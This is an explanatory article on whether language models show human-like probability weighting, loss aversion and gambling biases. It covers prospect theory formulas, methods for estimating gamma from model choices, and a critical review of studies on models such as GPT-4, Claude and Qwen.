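# Do language models reproduce human probability weighting and gambling biases in risky choices?

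## What are probability weighting, the favorite-longshot bias and the gambler's fallacy?

Probability weighting, the favorite-longshot bias and the gambler's fallacy are patterns that psychologists and economists have found in how people deal with chance. In probability weighting, people tend to value a 1% chance of a prize as if the chance were several times larger. The favorite-longshot bias is the tendency of bettors to lose more, on average, on outsiders than on favorites. The gambler's fallacy leads many people to expect tails after a coin has landed heads several times in a row. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of human-written text. People now ask them for advice on risky decisions or let them make the decisions, so it matters whether the models show the same patterns.

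In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most people avoid a gamble when its outcomes are described as gains but take it when the same outcomes are described as losses. If people receive $1,000 and must then choose between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000, most take the $500. If they receive $2,000 and must then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, most gamble. In both cases, the safe option leaves them with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000 at even odds. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put both questions 100 times to each of four language models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced the human reversal every time, while Llama 3 70B always took the safe option in both questions.

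### Expected value and attitudes to risk

A gamble, often called a "prospect" or "lottery" in the literature, is an option whose outcomes have known or unknown probabilities. Its expected value is its average payoff, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $1,000 has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, the same as a sure $500. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value and so has no reason to prefer either option. A risk-averse person will give up some expected value for safety, while a risk-seeking person will give some up for a chance of a larger payoff.

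The certainty equivalent measures these attitudes. It is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. Someone who is indifferent between a sure $400 and a 50% chance of $1,000 has a certainty equivalent of $400. This is $100 below the gamble's expected value of $500, and the size of that gap measures how risk averse the person is.

For decades economists explained risk aversion through expected utility, a theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put in its modern form in 1944. The chooser attaches a utility u(x) to each outcome x and picks the option with the highest sum

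EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Expected utility uses the probabilities unchanged, so a person's attitude to risk depends entirely on the shape of u. If utility is the square root of the amount, a 50% chance of $1,000 has an expected utility of 0.5 × √1,000, or about 15.8. Since √250 is also about 15.8, the certainty equivalent is $250. Expected utility can therefore explain a great deal of caution, but it can't explain the reversal above, provided that utility depends on the money the person ends up with, because the final amounts are identical in the two questions.

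### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, changes two things. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they multiply those values by decision weights that differ from the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied the formulas that many studies of language models now borrow. The value function is

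v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

In their data, the median α and β were both 0.88. An exponent below 1 means that each further dollar won or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25, so a loss weighed more than twice as much as an equal gain. The median participant needed a possible gain of $202 to accept a bet with an even chance of losing $100.

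For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the value is w(p) × v(x), where

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

and g stands for the parameter gamma. When gamma is 1, the formula returns p itself and there is no distortion. Below 1, small chances receive more weight than they should and large ones less. Above 1, small chances receive too little.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated gamma at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, where they called the parameter delta. Their participants were 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between gambles and lists of sure amounts. With a gamma of 0.61, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.19, nearly double the stated probability. To calculate this, 0.1 and 0.9 are each raised to the power 0.61, which gives about 0.245 and 0.938. Their sum, 1.183, raised to the power 1/0.61, is about 1.32, and 0.245 divided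 by 1.32 is about 0.19. The table adds other probabilities and, for contrast, an arbitrary gamma above 1.

| Stated probability | Weight at gamma = 0.61 (people, gains) | Weight at gamma = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The human curve of weight against probability is shaped like an inverted S. It climbs steeply from zero, staying above the diagonal (where weight equals probability) until a probability of about one third, then stays fairly flat through the middle and climbs steeply again just before certainty. Going from no chance to a 10% chance adds 0.19 to the weight, and going from 90% to certainty adds 0.29, but going from 30% to 40% adds only about 0.05. People therefore react strongly when something impossible becomes possible or something likely becomes certain, and rather weakly to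 changes in between.

The value and weighting functions can have opposite effects. A 10% chance of $50 has an expected value of $5. The curved value function alone would give a certainty equivalent of about $3.65, but adding the weighting function raises it to about $7.40. The students' median was $9, so the fitted curves predict the direction of the effect but understate its size here. The same arithmetic explains the opening choice. With the median parameters, a 50% chance of winning $1,000 is worth about $374, less than the $500 on offer, while a 50% chance of losing $1,000 is equivalent to a sure loss of about $408, which is better than losing $500.

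Tversky and Kahneman called the overall result a fourfold pattern. When the chance of a gain was 10% or less, 78% of the students' choices were risk seeking, and when it was 50% or more, 88% were risk averse. The pattern reversed for losses, with 80% of choices risk averse when the loss was unlikely and 87% risk seeking when it was likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. On this account, the same people can like both lottery tickets and insurance, since both involve paying extra because of a small probability.

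Tversky and Kahneman found their formula a good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the weight of 0.055 for a 1% chance is an extrapolation. They warned that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. Studies of other groups have also found values of gamma other than 0.61. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took its human benchmark of 0.685 from a 2010 experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) obtained 0.79 in its main analysis of 360 Americans. At those values, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.17 and 0.15 respectively. All three values of gamma imply that people overweight small chances and underweight large ones, but whether a model's gamma of 0.8 counts as human-like depends a good deal on which humans it is compared with.

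### Beliefs about random sequences

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that an independent random outcome becomes less likely after a run of the same outcome. For example, after a fair coin lands heads five times, someone might think tails is the better bet, though its chance is still one half. Before the first toss, six heads in a row and five heads followed by a tail each had a probability of 1/64. The person is right that six heads in a row is rare but overlooks that five of them have already occurred.

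The hot-hand belief is the opposite expectation, that a run will continue. For example, a roulette player might bet on red because red has just come up four times. On a fair wheel, this is as wrong as the gambler's fallacy. But past results do help predict the next one if the wheel might be crooked, or if the run is a tennis player's winning streak. A test of either belief, in a person or a model, therefore has to make clear that the outcomes are independent and the odds are fixed.

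### A pattern in betting prices

The favorite-longshot bias is the tendency of bets on unlikely outcomes to return less on average than bets on likely ones. For example, a contract might cost 5 cents and pay $1 if an outsider wins an election. If outsiders at that price win 5 times in 100, buyers break even. If they win only 4 times in 100, buyers lose 20% of their money on average. A contract on a favorite that costs 95 cents and wins 96 times in 100 earns its buyers about 1% on average.

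Real prices show the pattern, though not cleanly. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades on Polymarket, an online market for contracts of this kind. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. These figures are weighted by dollars spent, and the margin of error on the longshot loss is wide enough to include zero. The loss shrank to 6.3 cents when every contract counted equally, and it became a gain of 4.1 cents when contracts on the same event were grouped and every event counted equally. The bias on Polymarket therefore appears in the aggregate, but a few heavily traded events and events with many contracts account for much of it.

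### Why one can appear without the others

Probability weighting concerns how people value odds they already know. A person may correctly say that a ticket wins once in 100 draws and still pay far more than its expected value. The gambler's fallacy is a mistake about the odds themselves, so even someone who weights probabilities perfectly can make it. If such a person believes, after a run of heads, that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing tails, they will overpay for a bet on tails even though they value a 60% chance correctly.

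The favorite-longshot bias differs from probability weighting and the gambler's fallacy because it is a pattern in market prices, which many traders set together. Longshots would be overpriced if bettors knew the true odds but overweighted small probabilities, or if they weighted probabilities accurately but overestimated longshots' chances. Economists have also proposed explanations based on the information bettors hold and the design of markets. A single bettor, human or machine, can at most contribute to the pattern by buying longshots at prices that are too high, and we cannot tell why from the purchase alone.

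Bini and colleagues found that models can have some of these traits without others. They classed probability weighting as a bias of preference and the gambler's fallacy as a bias of belief, and they tested the gambler's fallacy by asking each model to estimate a probability instead of choosing an option. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, including the one on the gambler's fallacy. It mostly answered as people do on five of the six preference questions. On the sixth, which tested probability weighting, none of its 100 answers matched either the human pattern or the rational one. So a model can share people's loss aversion without sharing their weighting of small chances, even though prospect theory combines the two.

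In people, the line between valuing odds and misjudging them may be less sharp than these categories imply. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, point out that the same inverted-S curve appears when people estimate the percentage of black or white dots in an array, a task that involves no money or risk. They argue that the brain represents probabilities as noisy signals, and that the best guess from a noisy signal is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. If they are right, part of people's apparent preference for long odds is an error in perceiving the probability. A language model reads "10%" as text, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same perceptual noise, and a similar curve in a model could well have a different cause.

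### Conversational models, reasoning models and agents

The distinction between conversational and reasoning models matters for all of this. A conversational model answers without extended working. A reasoning model has been trained to write out a chain of working before it answers, often at length, and may compute the expected value of each option along the way. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) describes this working as "thinking" text generated before the final answer. Ge and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a conversational model, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models. Asking a conversational model to explain its choice does not turn it into a reasoning model, because the difference lies in the training.

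An LLM agent is a language model that acts over several steps, for example by placing a bet, seeing the result and deciding on the next one, or by using software to look up prices and make trades. Either type of model can be used as an agent. Agents also face gambles whose odds nobody states, which the classic questions leave out. Ge and colleagues imitated these gambles by showing models a list of past payoffs, such as 20 draws of which 15 paid $100 and 5 paid nothing, instead of stating the probabilities. A chooser who has only the list must first estimate the odds and then decide how much weight to give them, so an unusual choice may come from either step.

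## How is probability weighting measured in a language model?

Researchers infer gamma from choices between gambles and sure amounts, because they cannot observe it directly in a person or a model. They convert the choices into certainty equivalents or choice frequencies, then search for the values of gamma and utility curvature that best reproduce those numbers. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers, so its answers are easier to collect than people's, but they are just as hard to interpret.

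### Ladders of sure amounts

Researchers usually measure probability weighting in people with a list of choices. In one part of *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), participants chose between a 75% chance of $10 and a sure amount that rose from $0 in $1 steps. If someone prefers the gamble to a sure $6 but would take a sure $7 instead, their certainty equivalent is between $6 and $7, and researchers usually record the midpoint, $6.50.

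In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) adapted this ladder for models. They listed seven sure amounts below each gamble, asked the model to accept or reject each amount, and repeated every question 100 times. They analyzed a model only if at least 80% of its answers were consistent, meaning they had a single switching point. If a model accepts a sure loss of $70 but rejects a sure loss of $62, for example, its answers don't give a certainty equivalent. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met the 80% threshold.

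The spacing of the ladder also affects precision. One question offered a gamble with a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100. The sure losses were $50, $52.60, $56.41, $62.01, $70.23, $82.29 and $100. The gamble's expected value, a loss of $95, falls in the widest gap, so the answers are least precise where a risk-neutral model would switch. A second round of evenly spaced amounts narrows the range, but *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) still found the estimates imprecise for large outcomes. GPT-4o also often misread the size of losses, and when assigned a personality, it sometimes accepted or rejected every amount on the list.

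One team asked the model directly for its certainty equivalent. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar prompt, which gives the model $100 in capital and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble, as a single number. Asking directly is simpler, but it gives up the consistency check, and the number a model gives may not match the choices it would make.

### Choice frequencies

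The other common method skips the certainty equivalent and records how often a model picks one gamble over another. Wang and colleagues took 35 pairs of gambles from the 2010 experiment that supplied their human benchmark and put each pair to each model 256 times, which makes 8,960 choices. They linked the frequencies to prospect theory with a logistic rule:

P(choose K) = e^D / (1 + e^D),

where K and U are the two options and D is the value of K minus the value of U. If the options are equally good, D is zero and the model should pick each half the time.

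In one list, K pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise, while U pays a large prize with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise. The large prize rises from $68 to $1,700 down the list. A chooser with linear utility and no probability weighting values K at $19. It values U at $17 when the large prize is $125, $19.50 when it is $150 and $23 when it is $185. The choice rule predicts that this chooser picks K 88%, 38% and 2% of the time, respectively. To fit a language model's choices by maximum likelihood, a program tries many combinations of gamma, curvature and loss aversion and keeps the one that makes the recorded choices most probable.

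*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) showed that the logistic rule, which is only an assumption about how noise enters people's choices, is exact for a model that answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word). The model gives every possible next token a score, divides each score by the temperature (a setting that controls randomness), and draws a token at random with odds that follow the same formula. If A's score exceeds B's by 1 and the model can only answer A or B, it picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 81% at 0.7. Researchers can read the scores directly when a developer publishes the model's weights. Otherwise they have to estimate them from repeated answers.

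It remains an assumption that the scores track the values in prospect theory or any other theory. The temperature result also exposes a weakness in some fits, which don't separately account for how consistent a model is. Buchanan and Foster estimated a scale parameter that does this. The rule that Wang and colleagues used has no such parameter, so the model's consistency affects the estimates of curvature, loss aversion and gamma instead.

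### Is it gamma or utility curvature?

Suppose a model's certainty equivalent for a 10% chance of $100 is $18.60, nearly twice the expected value. This looks like overweighting of a small chance. With utility x^α, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning x is

x × w(p)^(1/α).

If utility is linear (α = 1) and gamma is 0.61, a 10% chance of $100 has a weight of 0.186 and so a certainty equivalent of $18.60. A chooser with no probability weighting and a utility of x^1.37 would give the same answer, since 0.1^(1/1.37) is also 0.186. This chooser treats the 10% chance as 10% but values large prizes more than proportionally.

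Changing the prize doesn't help. In the formula, the certainty equivalent is a fixed fraction of x, so both choosers would value a 10% chance of $1,000 at $186. Changing the probability does help:

| Chance of winning $100 | Gamma = 0.61, linear utility | No weighting, utility x^1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18.60 | $18.60 |
| 50% | $42 | $60 |
| 90% | $71 | $93 |

A model that answers $71 to the 90% question is underweighting a large probability, while one that answers $93 is only risk-seeking. A least-squares fit makes this comparison over many gambles at once by finding the gamma and α that minimize the average squared gap between the model's certainty equivalents and those the formula predicts.

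The 35 pairs that Wang and colleagues borrowed distinguish the two explanations in the same way. In the list above, the chooser with a gamma of 0.61 switches to U when the large prize reaches $93, and the chooser with utility x^1.37 switches only one row later, at $106. In a second list, K has a 90% chance of paying $40 and otherwise pays $30, while U has a 70% chance of paying a prize that rises from $54 to $130 and otherwise pays $5. The chooser with utility x^1.37 takes U from the first row, and the chooser with a gamma of 0.61 switches to U six rows later, when the prize reaches $68.

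Gambles at even odds are not enough to measure probability weighting. A certainty equivalent of $42 for a 50% chance of $100 fits a gamma of 0.61 with linear utility, but it fits no weighting and utility x^0.80 equally well. Even if a researcher knew the utility function, a 50% chance has nearly the same weight at a gamma of 0.61 as at 1.5, although small chances are overweighted at the first value and underweighted at the second. Wang and colleagues used 50/50 gambles only to estimate loss aversion, and a 2026 benchmark built on such gambles can provide a good deal of evidence about caution but little about how models treat longshots.

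### When a fit means little

A fitting program always returns a gamma, even for a model whose choices follow no pattern, so Wang and colleagues interpreted gamma only when the fit met two conditions. The mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of K choices, had to be at most 0.20. The pseudo-R², which measures how much better the theory predicts the choices than a coin toss would, had to be at least 0.10. Two of their seven models failed both. For one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, the predictions missed by 26 percentage points on average, yet the 95% confidence interval for gamma ran only from 0.875 to 0.919. The interval is narrow because the team computed it by simulating choices from the fitted theory, which assumes the theory is right.

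A model can also meet both conditions with an implausible fit. Qwen2.5-7B did so with an estimated loss aversion of 0.010, at the edge of the range the program searched, which would mean that losses barely affected its choices. Fit can differ between gains and losses. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) put 56 gambles to a Qwen model 100 times each and fitted curves to its certainty equivalents by least squares. When they told the model to answer as a man or a woman, the curves explained about 87% of the variation for gains but only 61% for gambles involving losses. The loss parameters were exactly 0.800, 0.600 and 0.700 in both roles, which suggests that the search stopped before finding the best fit.

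A theory can fit data well because it is accurate or because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports that prospect theory achieved 95% of the possible improvement in predicting people's average valuations of 25 gambles, and notes that either reason could explain this result. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, distinguish the two by measuring restrictiveness. They generate artificial rules for valuing gambles, requiring only that a gamble's value lie between its lowest and highest prize and not fall when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rises. They then fit the theory to each artificial rule and divide its remaining error by the error of plain expected value. A score near 0 means the theory can fit nearly any rule, and a score near 1 means it rules most of them out.

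Prospect theory with three parameters scored 0.123. When Fudenberg and colleagues removed the parameter that shifts the whole weighting curve up or down, leaving utility curvature and gamma, the score rose to 0.584. The two-parameter version predicted 4,459 real valuations by 179 people almost as well. A good fit by this version is therefore much stronger evidence that a chooser weights probabilities as the theory describes. With a gamma of 0.61, their weighting formula gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.79, while Tversky and Kahneman's older formula gives it 0.71, so gammas from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

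### What the prompt adds

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve non-reasoning models to choose between two identical portfolios labeled A and B. An unbiased chooser would split its answers evenly, but nine of the twelve put at least 95% of the probability on one label, on average, and most favored whichever option came first. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since either answer leads to the same portfolio. The bias matters more when measuring certainty equivalents, because a habit of picking A can decide the answer when two options are equally good.

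Researchers can cancel a model's preference for an option's position by asking every question twice, with the options swapped, and averaging the results. If the gamble leads by 1 point on its merits and being listed first adds 3 points to either option, the gamble leads by 4 when it comes first and trails by 2 when it comes second. The average is 1, its lead on merit alone. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of their 35 questions, but that doesn't cancel a preference for one position within each question. Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a plainly worse third option changed the odds between the original two, so listing seven amounts in one prompt might not give the same result as asking seven separate questions.

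The required answer format can also affect the measurement. When Llama 3.1 70B was told to reply with only A or B, it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Ge and colleagues asked for a letter alone, a letter with one sentence of explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation, which encourages the model to calculate expected values.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should be allowed to calculate expected values. Ross and colleagues printed the expected value in the question. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, because classic experiments ask people for quick, intuitive answers. They acknowledge that this may artificially limit the models. A gamma measured this way describes how a model behaves without a calculation it would normally do, so it may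 be a poor guide to how the same model would manage money when allowed to calculate.

Models may also have seen the questions during training. The NatWest and University College London team warn that popular psychological tests are probably in the training data, and recommend using a program to generate new questions. Ross and colleagues reworded the original prompts but could not rule out memorization. Wang and colleagues took the amounts in their 35 pairs directly from a published 2010 article.

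### Can noise look like probability weighting?

Suppose a model values every gamble at exactly its expected value, but one time in ten it answers with a random amount between $0 and $100. For a 10% chance of $100, its average answer is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $14, and for a 90% chance it is $86. With linear utility, fitting those averages gives a gamma of about 0.8, close to some human estimates, even though the model doesn't distort probabilities. Its median answers would still be $10 and $90, which is a good reason to use medians. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) makes a related argument about people, that the difficulty of comparing options produces the inverted-S curve. It predicts that the curve can reverse if the experimenter names a sure amount and asks what chance of the prize would be equally good. If preferences were stable, this question should reveal the same weighting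 as the usual one, which asks what sure amount is as good as the gamble.

Noise has also caused a dispute about the common ratio effect, a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky offered people 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. When they divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. This reversal violates expected utility theory, because dividing both chances by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so the same option should still be preferred. Probability weighting allows the reversal because the weights don't shrink in proportion to the chances. With a gamma of 0.61, going from certainty to 80% lowers the weight from 1 to 0.61, but going from 25% to 20% lowers it only from 0.29 to 0.26.

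Noise alone can produce what looks like a common ratio effect in a chooser who follows expected utility. Under the logistic rule, if the safer option has an advantage of 2, the chooser picks it 88% of the time. Cutting the chances of winning to a quarter of their original values reduces the advantage to 0.5, and the chooser then picks the safer option only 62% of the time. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect.

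Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can distort valuations too. If utility is curved, it can push an expected-utility chooser's average valuations almost anywhere. They also object to the noise model because adding the same kind of noise to every gamble can make someone choose an option that is worse in every respect. If the noise instead affects how much the person values each prize, the noise shrinks along with the probabilities, and the two choice rates should be equal.

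That objection is weaker for a language model. When a model answers with one token, it picks the answer by adding noise to its scores, so we should expect the drop from 88% to 62% if those scores follow expected utility on the same scale in both questions.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid's test is valid under either kind of noise. It counts a common ratio effect only if most choices favor the safe option in the first question and the riskier one in the second. A drop from 88% choosing the safe option to 62% doesn't count, because most choices still favor it. Of 143 earlier experiments on people, 79% showed the effect under the looser test and 41% under the strict one, while 7% showed a strict reversal in the opposite direction. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, 10% showed a strict reversal in each direction.

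The choice of gambles explains part of that gap. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested a chooser that weights probabilities (gamma and the utility exponent both 0.8) on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383, about one in ten, made the chooser reverse its choice. A model that never reverses its choice on a few arbitrary pairs may therefore still weight probabilities much as people do.

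## Do models that answer at once weight probabilities as people do?

Some conversational models overweight small chances much as people do, but they don't all share one curve. Fitted values of gamma for stated odds run from 0.58 to 3.65, compared with about 0.6 to 0.8 for people, and two studies of the same model can disagree on whether it distorts probabilities at all. The models all date from 2022 to 2025, so the results describe past models better than the ones people use now.

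### Straight for gains, bent for losses

Ross and colleagues fitted curves to the choices of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the only models that had passed their consistency test. For gains, neither model distorted probabilities. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted unlikely outcomes and underweighted likely ones more strongly than people do. Both models were also less risk averse than people with gains. With losses, GPT-4 Turbo tended to gamble, as people do, while GPT-4 preferred the sure loss.

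The prompt gave each gamble's expected value, so the model only had to compare two numbers, which makes the straight line for gains less surprising. The bent line for losses may partly reflect mistakes, because GPT-4 Turbo evaluated losses less reliably than GPT-4 and sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy called for. Fitting a curve to the choices can't separate such errors from distorted weighting of probabilities.

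Corazzini and colleagues found a similar split in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, using much the same design. Its gamma was 1.001 for gains and 0.800 for losses, and its loss aversion was 1.54, against 2.25 for people. With these parameters, the model would value a 10% chance of winning $100 at about $11, close to the expected value of $10. It would treat a 10% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of about $12.50, close to the human figure of $13. When the team told the model to answer as a man or as a woman, gamma for gains stayed near 1, at 0.97. The loss estimate is less trustworthy, because 0.800 looks like the suspiciously round loss parameters that the same fitting procedure returned for the two roles.

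### Three models choosing a row

In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had models choose between two gambles, rather than between a gamble and a sure amount. In the first list, option A had a 30% chance of paying $20 and paid $5 otherwise. Option B had a 10% chance of paying a large prize, which rose from $34 to $850 over 14 rows, and paid $2 otherwise. The model saw the whole list and gave only the number of the last row in which it would choose A. A risk-neutral chooser would answer 7, because B's expected value first exceeds A's $9.50 in row 8, where the prize rises from $75 to $92. A second list worked the same way with chances of 90% and 70%, and a third measured loss aversion.

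The team ran the lists 300 times on each of three models and fitted a different weighting formula from Tversky and Kahneman's,

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a).

Here too, a value of 1 means no distortion, and a value below 1 means that small chances get too much weight. Because the formulas differ, the weights are easier to compare than the parameters:

| Chooser | Parameter a | Weight on a 10% chance | Weight on a 90% chance |
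|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Jia and colleagues summarize this as a general tendency to overweight small probabilities, but only two of the three models had it. Individual runs also varied a good deal. Across GPT-4 Turbo's 300 runs, the parameter ranged from 0.445, a stronger distortion than the average person's, to 1.32. The published spread for Claude 3 Opus can't be right. The values are reported to lie between 0.555 and 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.256, but a standard deviation can't be more than about half the range.

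The instructions also required the model to name a row from 1 to 13, so it could not choose the same option in every row.

### Seven models, five acceptable fits

Wang and colleagues recorded choice frequencies on a similar set of lists and fitted Tversky and Kahneman's original formula. The last column of the table shows which models passed both of their tests of fit. The weights on a 10% chance are calculated from the fitted gammas.

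| Chooser | Sigma (utility exponent) | Gamma | Weight on a 10% chance | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.670 | 0.685 | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.19 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.16 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | 0.14 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | 0.13 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |
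| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 0.896 | 0.12 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | 0.001 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | 0.0003 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |

Of the five models that pass, Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-32B have a gamma below 1, and Mistral-7B distorts probabilities slightly more than people do. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen2.5-7B have gammas far above 1.

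In this formula, when gamma is 2 or more, the weight is below the stated probability for every chance between 0% and 100%. At GPT-5 Mini's gamma of 2.888, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.001, a 50% chance gets 0.21 and a 90% chance gets 0.82. This is not the human curve turned upside down, which would overweight large probabilities.

The fitted parameters also imply some strange choices. In one list, option U offers a 10% chance of a prize that rises from $68 on the first row to $1,700 on the last. GPT-5 Mini's parameters predict that it picks the safer option K 70% of the time on the first row and 69% on the last, where U has an expected value of $174.50 against $19 for K. Qwen2.5-7B's parameters predict 67% on both rows. With the human parameters, the predicted share of K choices falls from 84% to almost zero.

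The predictions missed Qwen2.5-7B's actual choices by less than 5 percentage points on average, so the size of the prize probably did have very little effect on the model's choices. A mild, fixed preference for the safer option, or for the letter K, would produce the same flat line. GPT-5 Mini's fitted loss aversion was 4.000, apparently the highest value the program allowed, and Qwen2.5-7B's was at the lowest. Both fits pass, but neither gamma is good evidence that a model underweights small chances in the way the theory means.

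Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more as prospect theory describes. The three Qwen models they tested don't follow this trend consistently. The smallest had the lowest average error, the middle one failed both tests, and the largest passed.

The team let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but told them not to calculate expected values. Their gammas of 2.888 and 0.814 therefore don't show how either model weights probabilities when it answers at once or when it reasons normally. The gammas also fall on opposite sides of 1, although both models got the same instruction.

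Wang and colleagues also write that the models are slightly less risk averse than people, but their estimates imply the opposite. They use the value function x^σ, in which a lower sigma means more risk aversion, and every model has a lower sigma than the human 0.670. Leaving probability weighting aside, someone with a sigma of 0.670 would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $36, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.495, would value it at about $25. The mistake is easy to make, because Jia and colleagues write the exponent as 1 − σ, so that a higher sigma means more risk aversion. The corrected reading is still tentative, because a model that answers erratically will tend to get a low sigma whatever its attitude to risk.

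### When good play counts as distortion

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim that models distort probabilities in the opposite direction from people, in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave 120 people and five models the Cambridge Gambling Task, a standard psychological test. In each of 64 rounds, the player sees ten boxes, split between red and blue in a ratio from 6:4 to 9:1. One box hides a coin. The player guesses that box's color and stakes 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on the guess. Three models were conversational (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and two were reasoning models (o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1). All five had to write down their reasons before choosing, so none strictly answered at once.

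Li and colleagues fitted a parameter for probability distortion and found it significantly higher in all five models than in people. They concluded that the models overweight likely events and underweight unlikely ones, which is the reverse of the inverted S.

The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If r is the share of red boxes and the player has no bias toward either color, the chance of guessing red is

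r^k / (r^k + (1 − r)^k),

where k is the distortion parameter. With six red boxes out of ten, a k of 1 means that the player guesses red 60% of the time. A k of 2 means 69%, and a k of 5 means 88%. Guessing red is the right move every time, though, and a player who does so in 99% of such rounds needs a k of about 11. The models chose the majority color almost always, whatever the split, while people often didn't when the split was close. The fit then treats the rate of guessing red as the player's belief about where the coin is, and so it records nearly perfect play as extreme distortion.

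The stakes are better evidence, and the models hardly adjusted theirs to the split between colors. People staked about a quarter of their points when the split was close and much more when it was lopsided. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% at every split, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 60%, and GPT-4o generally less than half. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30%, with some increase at the safest splits. Always staking the maximum on the majority color gives the highest expected score, so the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were close to the best strategy. This doesn't justify GPT-4o's flat, moderate stakes. If GPT-4o had believed that a 60% chance was close to certain, it should have bet far more.

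### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models sixteen classic questions, 100 times each, and sorted the answers into three groups instead of fitting curves. They classed an answer as rational if it followed expected utility and the laws of probability, human-like if it matched the most common mistake people made in earlier experiments, and "other" if it did neither. The models gave their choice first and then a short explanation.

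The twelve models come from four families, each with a large model (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B), a smaller model of the same generation, and a predecessor. The sorting by size is rough, because GPT-4o counts as the smaller version of GPT-4 even though it scored higher on a general knowledge test (88.7 against 86.5).

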